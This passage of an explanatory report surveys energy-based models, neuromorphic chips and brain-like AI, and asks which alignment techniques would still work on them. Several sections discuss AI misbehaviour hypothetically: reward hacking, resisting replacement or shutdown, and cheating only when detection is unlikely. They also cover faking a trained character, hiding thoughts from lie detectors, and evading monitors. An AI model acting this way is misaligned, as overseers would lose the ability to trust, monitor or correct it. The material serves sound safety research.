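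A year later, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a slightly larger scale in *OpenEBFM*. They trained models with 268 million to 1.03 billion weights and found that these beat GPT-style models on most of 26 tasks. On two text collections, the energy-based models matched the final performance of the GPT-style models with 1.04 and 1.61 billion fewer tokens of training text. These comparisons hold the amount of text equal, but the energy-based model needs extra computation for each token. Its energy also scores a hidden state rather than an answer, and the model improves that state by a single step of gradient descent before it produces ordinary word probabilities.

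The most impressive results come from puzzles. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 1.8 million weights that solved 99.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles at the first attempt. Making five attempts and choosing the one with the lowest energy raised this to 99.9%. The energy contributed much of the accuracy: when they replaced it with a directly learned update rule, first-attempt accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. The network matched its closest competitor with up to 345 times less computation, partly because it needed 8 attempts instead of 128 and stopped searching once its hidden state had settled. As with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which inspired the failed forecast of July 2025, nobody has yet shown that this success extends to language.

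### LeCun's joint-embedding models

Yann LeCun pursues a related design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video model that predicts every pixel has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA converts each scene into a compact representation and predicts only the next representation. The distance between the prediction and what actually follows can serve as the energy. Training has to prevent the model from giving every scene the same representation, because that would make every prediction trivially perfect.

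*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents this by forcing the representations to spread out in a particular pattern. The model controls robots by sampling possible actions and using its predictions to evaluate them. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. This is a large improvement, but these models are still far from general competence, since even this one fails more than half of the long tasks.

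LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has published less work to judge it by. LeCun told a summit in July 2026 that LLMs are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from researchers close to LeCun supported the training objective but showed that current models are still brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that AMI Labs and its competitors disclose little about their progress. AMI Labs' funding is therefore better evidence of investors' interest than of technical success.

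### How little of the paradigm changes

The table shows what is new in each of the three systems for language and puzzles.

| System | What the energy scores | How the model uses it | How the weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone and colleagues | The text so far and a guess at the next word | Improves the guess over several steps | Backpropagation through the search |
| Pu and colleagues | The text so far and a hidden state | Improves the state in one step, then predicts a word | Backpropagation |
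| Chen and colleagues | A puzzle and a hidden state | Improves the state until it settles, then reads off the solution | Backpropagation through the last part of the search |

All three are transformers. They use backpropagation even when answering questions, to find which way to move a guess or hidden state. This makes them more dependent on gradients than LLMs are, and they would be harder to move to hardware that can't calculate gradients. Chen and colleagues also had to write custom GPU kernels to make training fast enough. This kind of work made capsule networks hard to test, but here the researchers did it and got a competitive result.

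### Feedback training already has an energy-based optimum

Feedback training maximises the reward r(x, y) minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which gives an answer the probability ρ(y|x). The best possible result of this training is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is an energy-based model at temperature β, in which an answer's energy is −r(x, y) − β log ρ(y|x). An answer has lower energy if it earns a higher reward or if the starting model was more likely to give it.

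Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. A's weight is 0.8 × e⁰, or 0.80, and B's is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. Dividing B's weight by the total of 2.28 gives B a probability of about 65%.

The 65% model is a good compromise because it scores 0.41 on the whole objective, and no other mixture scores higher. An unchanged model scores 0.20, because it gets B's reward a fifth of the time and incurs no penalty. A model that always answers B gets a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.80, so it also scores about 0.20.

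The value of β decides how far the reward can pull the model from where it started.

| β | Probability of answer B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

Real training only approximates these figures, because it adjusts one network using a limited number of answers. But the formula shows alignment researchers already work with learned energies under another name. When a chatbot exploits a flaw in its reward model, it has found an answer whose energy is wrongly low. Dai and Du note that a higher temperature limits this exploitation by keeping the chatbot closer to its starting point.

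Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect. Dai and Du show that if a program generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, the result is an energy-based model with a temperature of 1/(N − 1), provided the reward is first converted to a ranking. Generating more answers is therefore like lowering the temperature, and gives the program more chances to exploit errors in the reward.

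### Guardrails as extra energy terms

LeCun proposes an AI that chooses its actions by search. A world model predicts the results of each plan, a cost module converts the prediction into an energy, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest energy. The energy is a sum of terms, some of which describe the task, while others, which LeCun calls guardrails, stay fixed for every task. A prompt can sometimes get a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse, but in this design a prompt could change only the task, and the guardrails would still be added to the energy of every plan.

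Adding terms at run time works in small problems. Dai and Du describe a path planner that learned in mazes with six obstacles. When researchers added the energies for further obstacles, the planner found a route without retraining. In another experiment, a network learned only that a row of a chessboard must contain one queen. Researchers added up its energies for all the rows, columns and diagonals, and by minimising the total they placed eight queens so that none attacked another.

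LLMs can accept extra terms too. A program can sample several answers and use a separate checker to choose among them. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which trains a small energy model to steer an LLM that outside developers can reach only through a programming interface (API). An energy-based planner can go further by using the slope of a constraint to improve a plan, whereas the LLM's checker can only accept or reject what the LLM has written. This advantage is real but smaller than the general claim implies.

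Dai and Du also warn that separately trained energies have no common scale, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. For example, a delivery robot's route across a playground might have an energy of 2, and the route round it an energy of 5. A guardrail that adds 4 for crossing the playground raises the first route's total to 6, so the robot goes round. If roadworks then raise the longer route's energy to 9, the robot crosses the playground. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent this, but the robot might then do something worse to avoid a car park that its camera mistook for a playground.

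### Byrnes's objection

LeCun's 2022 paper proposed an "intrinsic cost" that would play the part of innate drives such as pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in other people's joy, and that must be "immutable and not subject to learning". Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that such an architecture might produce a safe AI, but objects that nobody knows what to put in the cost module.

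Byrnes argues that several of these drives would work against human control. A robot that avoids hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list doesn't solve the problem, because almost any goal, even just designing a better solar cell, gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

The drives that are supposed to make the AI kind are also hard to specify. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how someone might build them. People could label video frames by whether the humans nearby are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers could train a network to predict these labels, then freeze it and put it in the cost module. But an AI could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could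 also edit films of happy people until some odd texture produced an even better score.

Since Byrnes had to fill in the details himself, his examples don't prove that every version of the proposal would fail. But they do show that a cost can be fixed without being correct. A fixed cost protects against gradual drift and tampering by users, but it also preserves its designers' mistakes, and an AI minimizing a mistaken cost would have a reason to resist replacement. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet the objection. The need for changes supports Byrnes's main point that the architecture alone doesn't solve the problem.

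### When the search finds the errors

An energy function that is right almost everywhere can still be dangerous if a search for low energy leads to the places where it is wrong. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but wrongly gets a lower energy than any good plan. A system that considers 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. If the system finds a harmful plan of this kind, it chooses it, because that plan looks best. Gradient descent could find such a plan much sooner, because it follows the slopes towards low energy instead of sampling at random.

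Byrnes argues that the frozen network in LeCun's design may misjudge situations unlike any in its training examples, and so may the critic, a second network that learns to estimate a plan's future costs. An AI that can invent new technology would consider many such situations.

The experiments give some reason for optimism. Chen and colleagues found that wrong Sudoku solutions usually ended with higher energies than right ones, and choosing the lowest-energy solution worked almost as well as using the answer key. When they trained the network without a penalty for settling on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 45%. Gladstone and colleagues report that their model became more robust to its own errors as training continued. But every Sudoku has a known solution to train on, and there is no answer key for whether a plan is good for people, especially if the plan is new.

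Feedback training suggests a partial remedy. Its formula includes the starting model's probability, which gives a high energy to answers that model would be very unlikely to produce. A planner can have a similar term that gives a high energy to plans very different from those in its training data. This term would rule out the harmful plan in the example of the 10,000 plans if that plan was also unusual. It would also rule out good new ideas, so developers who want an AI to make discoveries will be tempted to weaken it.

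### Which alignment techniques keep working

Most of the techniques in the earlier table would carry over, because these systems are trainable neural networks with readable activations and gradients. Behavioural evaluations, however, would have to give a system at least as much search as its users will have. A model tested with ten search steps and released with a thousand could behave differently, even though its weights are the same. Chen and colleagues' network kept improving when it took more steps than it had in training, and a search for harmful plans might improve in the same way.

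Feedback training would need a small change. We can't calculate the usual drift penalty for an energy-based model without the normalising sum, but the sum cancels out when we compare two answers to the same question. *Direct preference optimisation*, a method already used to train many LLMs, needs only such comparisons. It raises the relative probability of the answer people preferred, without a separate reward model, and should work on energies in much the same way.

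Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders can still read or change the activations, but researchers would have to choose which step of the search to examine. They faced the same choice with diffusion language models and found workable answers. For activation patching, they would also need to repeat the search from the same random starting point, so that any difference in the result came from the patch.

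Separate energy terms would make it easier to explain why a system chose a particular plan. If the robot went round the playground, an engineer could see from the totals that the guardrail had caused the detour. The engineer could also calculate the energy of a plan the robot didn't choose, to find out how close the robot came to choosing it. Explaining why a learned term gave the score it did would still take interpretability research.

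Chain-of-thought monitoring would be weakened most, though how much depends on the design. Gladstone and colleagues' model still writes one word at a time, so a larger version could write out its reasoning, but it could also do more computation between words. If a network with 50 layers takes ten search steps for each word, a result can pass through at least 500 layers before anything appears in the text.

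When the search takes place entirely in a hidden state, as in Chen and colleagues' network, there may be no written reasoning. Researchers can convert the state into a Sudoku grid at any step and watch the solution improve, but each grid is only a draft of the answer. With a business plan, they might see a false invoice appear at step 40 and the energy then fall from 3.0 to 2.5, but the drafts wouldn't show whether it fell because the invoice balanced the accounts or because an auditor would be unlikely to notice it. A chain of thought sometimes includes such a reason explicitly.

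Language models could help make up for this loss by testing an energy function before anyone relies on it. They could propose thousands of plans that people would reject, and engineers could check whether the function gave any of them a low energy. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* recommends studying LeCun's architecture even if nobody ever builds it, because finding its flaws is good practice for judging safety proposals that AI systems write. Researchers will need that skill if they let language models design the guardrails too.

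## Neuromorphic hardware and brain-like learning

Engineers can imitate the brain's hardware, its way of learning, or both. Neuromorphic chips imitate the hardware, and the language models that run on them today mostly come from ordinary deep learning. A brain-like learning algorithm, if anyone finds one, could run on GPUs. The chips mainly raise practical questions for alignment research, such as how to test a system that nobody can copy. A brain-like algorithm could be a more serious problem, because it might not learn by imitating people, and that imitation may be much of the reason language models behave as well as they do.

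### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron stays silent until enough input has built up, then sends a brief all-or-nothing signal. The usual model is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, which keeps a running total V, called its potential, and updates it at every time step:

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + …

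Each s is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't, and each w is the weight of a connection. The number λ is the share of the old potential that remains from one step to the next, and the rest leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to 0.

Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has one input with a weight of 0.5.

| Step | Input spike? | Potential left from before | Potential with input | Result |
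|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | Silent |
| 2 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 | Silent |
| 3 | No | 0.72 | 0.72 | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | 0.58 | 1.08 | Spikes, returns to 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | Silent |

The neuron fired because three input spikes came close together. If the input had spiked only every fourth step, the potential would never have risen above 0.85, and the neuron would not have fired.

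Backpropagation needs smooth slopes, but a spike is a sudden jump. Developers therefore either train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one, or use a *surrogate gradient*, which keeps the jump when the network runs forwards but treats it as a smooth curve when calculating slopes. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) say in *SpikingBrain2.0* that realistic spiking neurons are still poorly suited to large-scale training. GPUs need work they can do in parallel, but each step of a spiking neuron depends on the one before, and a single spike carries very little information.

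### Where the energy saving comes from

A spiking chip does no computation for a connection whose input is silent. When a spike arrives, it counts as 1, so the chip only has to add the connection's weight and doesn't have to multiply.

Keeping memory beside the computing circuits can save more energy. On chips of the early 2010s, fetching a 32-bit number from separate memory took roughly 640 picojoules, and multiplying two such numbers took about 4. A layer with a million weights that handled one input would use 640 microjoules for fetching and 4 for multiplying. GPUs reduce the energy used for fetching by applying each fetched weight to many inputs. With a batch of 160, fetching would use about as much energy as multiplying. So a drone that processes one camera image at a time has much more to gain from a neuromorphic chip than a company that serves thousands of chatbot users at once.

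### The main systems

| System | Design | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel, 2021) | Digital and spiking; can change its weights while running | Up to a million neurons per chip |
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in one machine | 1.15 billion neurons, up to 2,600 watts |
| SpiNNaker 2 (Dresden and Manchester) | Many small general-purpose processors, so that programmers can choose the neuron model | 152 processors per chip |
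| NorthPole (IBM, 2023) | Digital, without spikes; memory spread among 256 cores | 224 megabytes of memory per chip |
| Analogue in-memory chips | Each weight is a physical property of a tiny device | 35 million devices on IBM's 2023 speech chip |

Hala Point has about one neuron for every 75 in a human brain, and its neurons are far simpler.

IBM's NorthPole chip has the best published result on an ordinary language model. In 2024 IBM used 16 of the chips to run a model with 3 billion weights. They produced 28,356 tokens a second and drew 672 watts. But the whole model had to fit in the chips' own memory, and a model with a trillion weights, at four bits each, would fill more than 2,200 chips.

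An analogue chip stores each weight as the conductance of a device, which is how easily current flows through it. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the wire carries the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs without the chip having to fetch the weights. But no two devices are quite alike, and their conductance drifts.

### Spiking language models

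*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's chip. In preliminary results, the model ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy. Leading language models are at least a thousand times larger.

SpikingBrain2.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has 5 billion weights. Pan and colleagues made it from Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, by replacing the attention mechanism in 35 of its 36 layers and retraining it for 4,656 GPU-hours. It scored 69.0% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 73.1% for Qwen. On a hard mathematics competition, the version trained to reason scored 33%, compared with 77% for Qwen's reasoning version. Further training raised SpikingBrain2.0's score only to 47%. Pan and colleagues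 blame a shortage of equally difficult training problems.

Its spikes mostly encode numbers. The model rounds each activation to a whole number, and the chip sends the number's binary digits one after another, with a spike for each 1. The number 5, or 0000101, becomes two spikes in seven steps. The receiving circuit adds the weight once for each spike, scaled by the digit's place value, which gives the same product as ordinary multiplication. About 36% of the steps contain a spike. Rounding lowered average accuracy by only 0.7%.

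In a simulated chip, this scheme cut power from 593 to 317 milliwatts. The energy saving per answer may be smaller, because sending digits one at a time may take longer. The most striking speed figure, a tenfold shorter wait before the first word of a reply to a 4-million-token text, comes from the new attention mechanism running on GPUs. An earlier model, SpikingBrain1.0, had versions with 7 and 76 billion weights, and its claimed fortyfold energy saving was theoretical. So the largest spiking language models are products of deep learning, and the published evidence that they save energy at that size comes from calculation and simulation.

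### When a trained network moves to a new chip

If a network learns on GPUs and only runs on a neuromorphic chip, nearly all alignment work still applies. The weights are in a file, so developers can copy them, restore an old version, and examine the original on a GPU. Probes trained on SpikingBrain's rounded activations should work just as well on the spiking version, because the spikes encode the same numbers.

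Developers have to test the converted model as well as the original. It was hard to tell from SpikingBrain's average scores that it had trouble with hard mathematics, and it would be just as hard to tell from them if it had stopped refusing dangerous requests. On an analogue chip, noise would also change the answers slightly from run to run. If a probability varied by about 0.1 between runs, researchers would have to average about 100 runs to measure it to within 0.01, which would make activation patching much slower.

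### When the chip does the learning

Loihi 2 can also learn from local rules, in which each connection changes using only what happens at its two ends. In *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one, and weaker if it spikes just after. The rule finds patterns but has no information about whether the resulting behaviour was good. To supply that, designers can broadcast a reward R to the whole chip:

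change in weight = η × R × e

Here η is the learning rate and e is a fading record of recent activity at that connection. With η at 0.05 and a reward R of 2, a connection with a record of 0.9 grows by 0.09 and one with a record of 0.1 grows by 0.01, regardless of which one caused the success. In feedback training, a reward model could supply R. But one number for the whole network gives far less guidance than backpropagation does, and nobody has trained a capable language model this way.

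On a digital chip, engineers can still read out and save the weights. But copies of a model diverge once they start learning from different users, and researchers need the saved state and the exact timing of every input to repeat a run. Learning could also remove the stable units that probes depend on.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton proposed a more radical change in 2022. Computer scientists normally insist that a program should work the same way on any machine. Hinton argued that if they gave up this requirement, they could use very cheap, low-power analogue devices and let each device learn to work with its own defects. The learned values would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the hardware failed, so Hinton called this *mortal computation*.

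Suppose a connection on device A passes on only 80% of the strength it should. Learning compensates by setting the weight to 1.25, for an effective strength of 1. On device B, the same connection passes on 110%, so a copied weight of 1.25 has an effective strength of about 1.38, and billions of such errors would ruin the network.

Backpropagation needs an accurate description of what the hardware computes, and nobody would have one. Hinton suggested the *forward-forward algorithm* instead. It runs the network forwards on real data and again on false data, and adjusts each layer to be more active for the real data and less active for the false.

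A device's owner would have to pass on what it has learned by *distillation*, which means training a new device to give the same answers as the old one to a set of questions. This copies only the behaviour that the questions bring out. If the old device misbehaves on one input in a million, 100,000 random questions have about a 10% chance of including such an input. The new device might therefore not inherit a hidden fault, but it could just as easily fail to inherit a rarely used safeguard.

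| What alignment work relies on | GPU-trained network on a new chip | Learning on a digital chip | Mortal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Yes | Yes, but the copies drift apart | No |
| Repeating a run exactly | Usually on digital chips; only on average on analogue ones | With the saved state and the same input timing | Only on average |
| Saving a version and returning to it | Yes | Yes | No |
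| Reading internal states | Yes, including on the GPU original | Yes, but their meaning may change | Only where the device has sensors |
| Testing once before release | Yes, after conversion | No | No, and each device needs its own tests |

Without copies, an automated auditor such as Petri would have to hold its conversations one after another, and each might change the device before the next. Researchers also couldn't give one copy a deliberate flaw and keep an untouched copy for comparison. But a mortal system couldn't escape by copying its weights to another computer.

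Mortal computation also has a commercial weakness, which Hinton later emphasised. Thousands of identical digital models can learn from different data and then pool their changes by averaging their weights. A company with a million mortal devices would have to teach each one separately, because they can't combine what they learn in this way. Mortal computation is therefore the least likely of the hardware changes to produce the leading AI systems, though it might suit cheap sensors and toys.

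### Why continual learning makes evaluations expire

An evaluation before release describes the system as it was when it was tested. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes AI systems that remember only the current conversation, those that also keep an external store of notes, and those that change their own weights. Chatbots that save notes about their users are already in the second group, and they did not need new hardware to get there.

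Changing the weights is the most serious case for safety. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights that later learning changes, and nothing protects it. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it, then keeps learning from its users. If each week's updates had a 1% chance of breaking that refusal, the chance of a failure within a year would be 41%.

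Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and their co-authors discuss such changes in a series of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that developers now apply safety measures last, so no later training can undo them. If a model keeps learning, what it learns later could undo them. The model's goals could also shift as it thinks about them and tries to make them consistent, or as copies pick up one another's goals from a shared memory.

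Stephanie Chan similarly pointed out in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single base model that doesn't change. Chan was also testing whether a model that first identifies its task can update its weights more selectively, which might preserve its safety training along with its other skills.

The simplest remedy is to save a version every week, test it, and return to the previous version if the new one fails. This works for digital systems, but the tests must stay out of the data the model learns from. Otherwise the model may learn to pass them, as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to do. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests character training strong enough to survive even direct retraining of the weights, but this would also make a bad character harder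 for developers to correct.

### Low-power chips and rules that count computing

Some laws regulate models according to how much computation went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts integer operations as well. A chip that mostly added integers could do a great deal of training without approaching the EU threshold, though legislators could fix this by adopting California's wording.

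Lower power consumption would be harder to deal with, because it would make a large training run easier to hide without changing the number of operations. If a run that now needs 100 megawatts needed only 1, its electricity use would no longer make it stand out. This isn't yet a pressing problem, because companies don't train large models on neuromorphic chips.

A more efficient learning algorithm would undermine limits on computing hardware, whatever the type of chip. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes assumes that brain-like AI would need so little computing power that tracking training runs worldwide would be an unprecedented challenge. This is speculative, but if he is right, a limit set for today's language models would not cover the most dangerous systems.

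### An AI built around a reward function

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to overtake language models. By "brain-like" he means that it would use the same learning methods as the brain, not that it would run on spiking chips. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a sympathetic account of the theory behind his view. In this theory, one part of the brain, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. Another part, mostly hardwired, supplies the drives and rewards that determine what the first part learns to want.

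In an AI, the learning part would have a world model and a critic, much like those in LeCun's design, except that the critic would estimate rewards instead of costs. The system carries out the plan that the critic rates highest, receives a reward, and corrects the critic. A standard form of the correction is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for what comes next − old estimate).

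If the critic rates a plan at 5, the plan earns −10 with no later reward, and α is 0.1, the estimate falls to 3.5. Repeated failures would lower it further. But the critic corrects its estimate only after the plan has been carried out, which is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

The hardwired part would be a reward function in the source code. In the 2026 revision of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes says that programmers could write any reward function they liked, but that nobody knows what to write to make the AI care whether people live or die. Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that LeCun's cost module has the same problem.

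### Why language-model techniques might fail on it

Byrnes's main argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) is that language models pick up human habits of kindness and common sense along with human skills, because pretraining works by imitation. A reward-driven AI can learn from people without picking up their habits. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it doesn't acquire any wish to queue or to be polite to him.

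Byrnes uses made-up figures for a difficult proof to show how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. A network with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. That chance rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after feedback training and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement.

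This matters for feedback training, which Byrnes calls a "gentle thumb on the scale". Its drift penalty keeps a model close to its original behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour is good. The penalty for always giving one answer is β times the negative logarithm of that answer's original probability. For Byrnes's proof, that is 6.9β after pretraining but 115β for a network with random weights. Developers would have to make β about 17 times smaller for the untrained network to learn the proof for the same reward, and the penalty would have no good behaviour to preserve.

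Without that restraint, the AI would search hard for whatever the reward function scores highly, including outcomes it scores highly by mistake. Byrnes recalls a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Rewarding good behaviour also rewards an AI that merely avoids getting caught misbehaving. Suppose cheating gains 10 points and getting caught loses 100. If overseers catch 20% of cheating, the AI loses 10 points on average each time it cheats. But if it cheats only when its chance of being caught is 5%, it gains 5 points on average.

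Byrnes also doubts that language models could serve as overseers, which is the main hope for indirect transfer. He thinks they are trustworthy enough but not capable enough. If a new AI has spent six months building a company, a language model supervising it can't judge one decision without learning most of what the AI has learned, and that learning might change the supervisor's own goals. Interpretability would be difficult for a similar reason, because researchers would have to keep pausing the AI to re-examine a world model with millions of changing entries, while a less careful competitor let its system run.

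### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt answered that feedback training, interpretability and AI control could be transferred straightforwardly to such a system. He and Byrnes disagree less than it seems about whether the techniques could be applied, since a reward model can train a brain-like AI and a probe can read its activations. Byrnes claims that the resulting system would still be dangerous. His arguments affect AI control the least, because it doesn't assume that the system is well-meaning. For example, a monitor that failed to understand a six-month business plan might still notice an attempt to copy the weights.

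If developers combine the new system with language models, as Greenblatt expects, feedback training would also keep its good starting point. Byrnes replies that this wouldn't last. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines sealing AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asking them to invent new sciences, as people have done since the Stone Age. He argues that the AIs would have to decide which new ideas to keep based on what works, and that with enough learning this would dilute whatever they had picked up from human text.

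One commenter objected that developers could continue character training throughout, so that it always made up some of the AI's learning. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. This seems like a good answer to the claim that dilution is inevitable, but it depends on developers paying for the extra training and on the AI not learning to fake the character.

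Another commenter argues that evolution favoured people who really cared about their friends, because those who only pretended would usually be found out. The commenter adds that overseers of an AI would have even better means of detecting pretence, since they could read its internals and run experiments on it. Byrnes replies that most people find pretending hard because it is emotionally draining, which may not be true of an AI. He also says that training an AI against a lie detector teaches it to hide its thoughts, and that evolution selected our reward function, whereas programmers usually write an AI's themselves.

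Critics also proposed replacing the formula with a language model that judges behaviour by written principles. Byrnes thinks a strong planner would find the judge's errors too. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had greatly reduced reward hacking between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. That is evidence that developers can fix cheating they can see, but Byrnes is more worried about an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, because developers might not get another chance after a single failure.

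The evidence can't settle this yet because nobody has built the system Byrnes describes. His examples come from game-playing programs with narrow goals, and the reassuring ones come from language models.

### Rewards modelled on human drives

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, since people also learn from rewards and most are not ruthless. He is trying to work out which innate rewards make people kind. One candidate is *sympathy reward*, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. On its own, it could lead an AI to drug people into happiness, as in his objection to LeCun's design. Another is *approval reward*, which makes it pleasant to think that someone we admire thinks well of us, and which grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out of an AI the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

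He lists several ways this could go wrong. The AI might have no more sympathy for people than people have for bacteria, or it might spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human honesty may also depend on the possibility of being caught, which would matter little to an AI far more powerful than anyone watching it. Byrnes argues both sides of this last point without fully resolving it.

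These rewards depend on what the AI believes about another person's feelings, not just on what it does. The reward function would therefore have to locate those beliefs in a world model that the AI had learned and kept revising. A linear probe can do something similar in a language model with fixed weights. In a brain-like AI, a probe that stopped tracking the belief would give the wrong reward, and the AI would keep learning from that reward.
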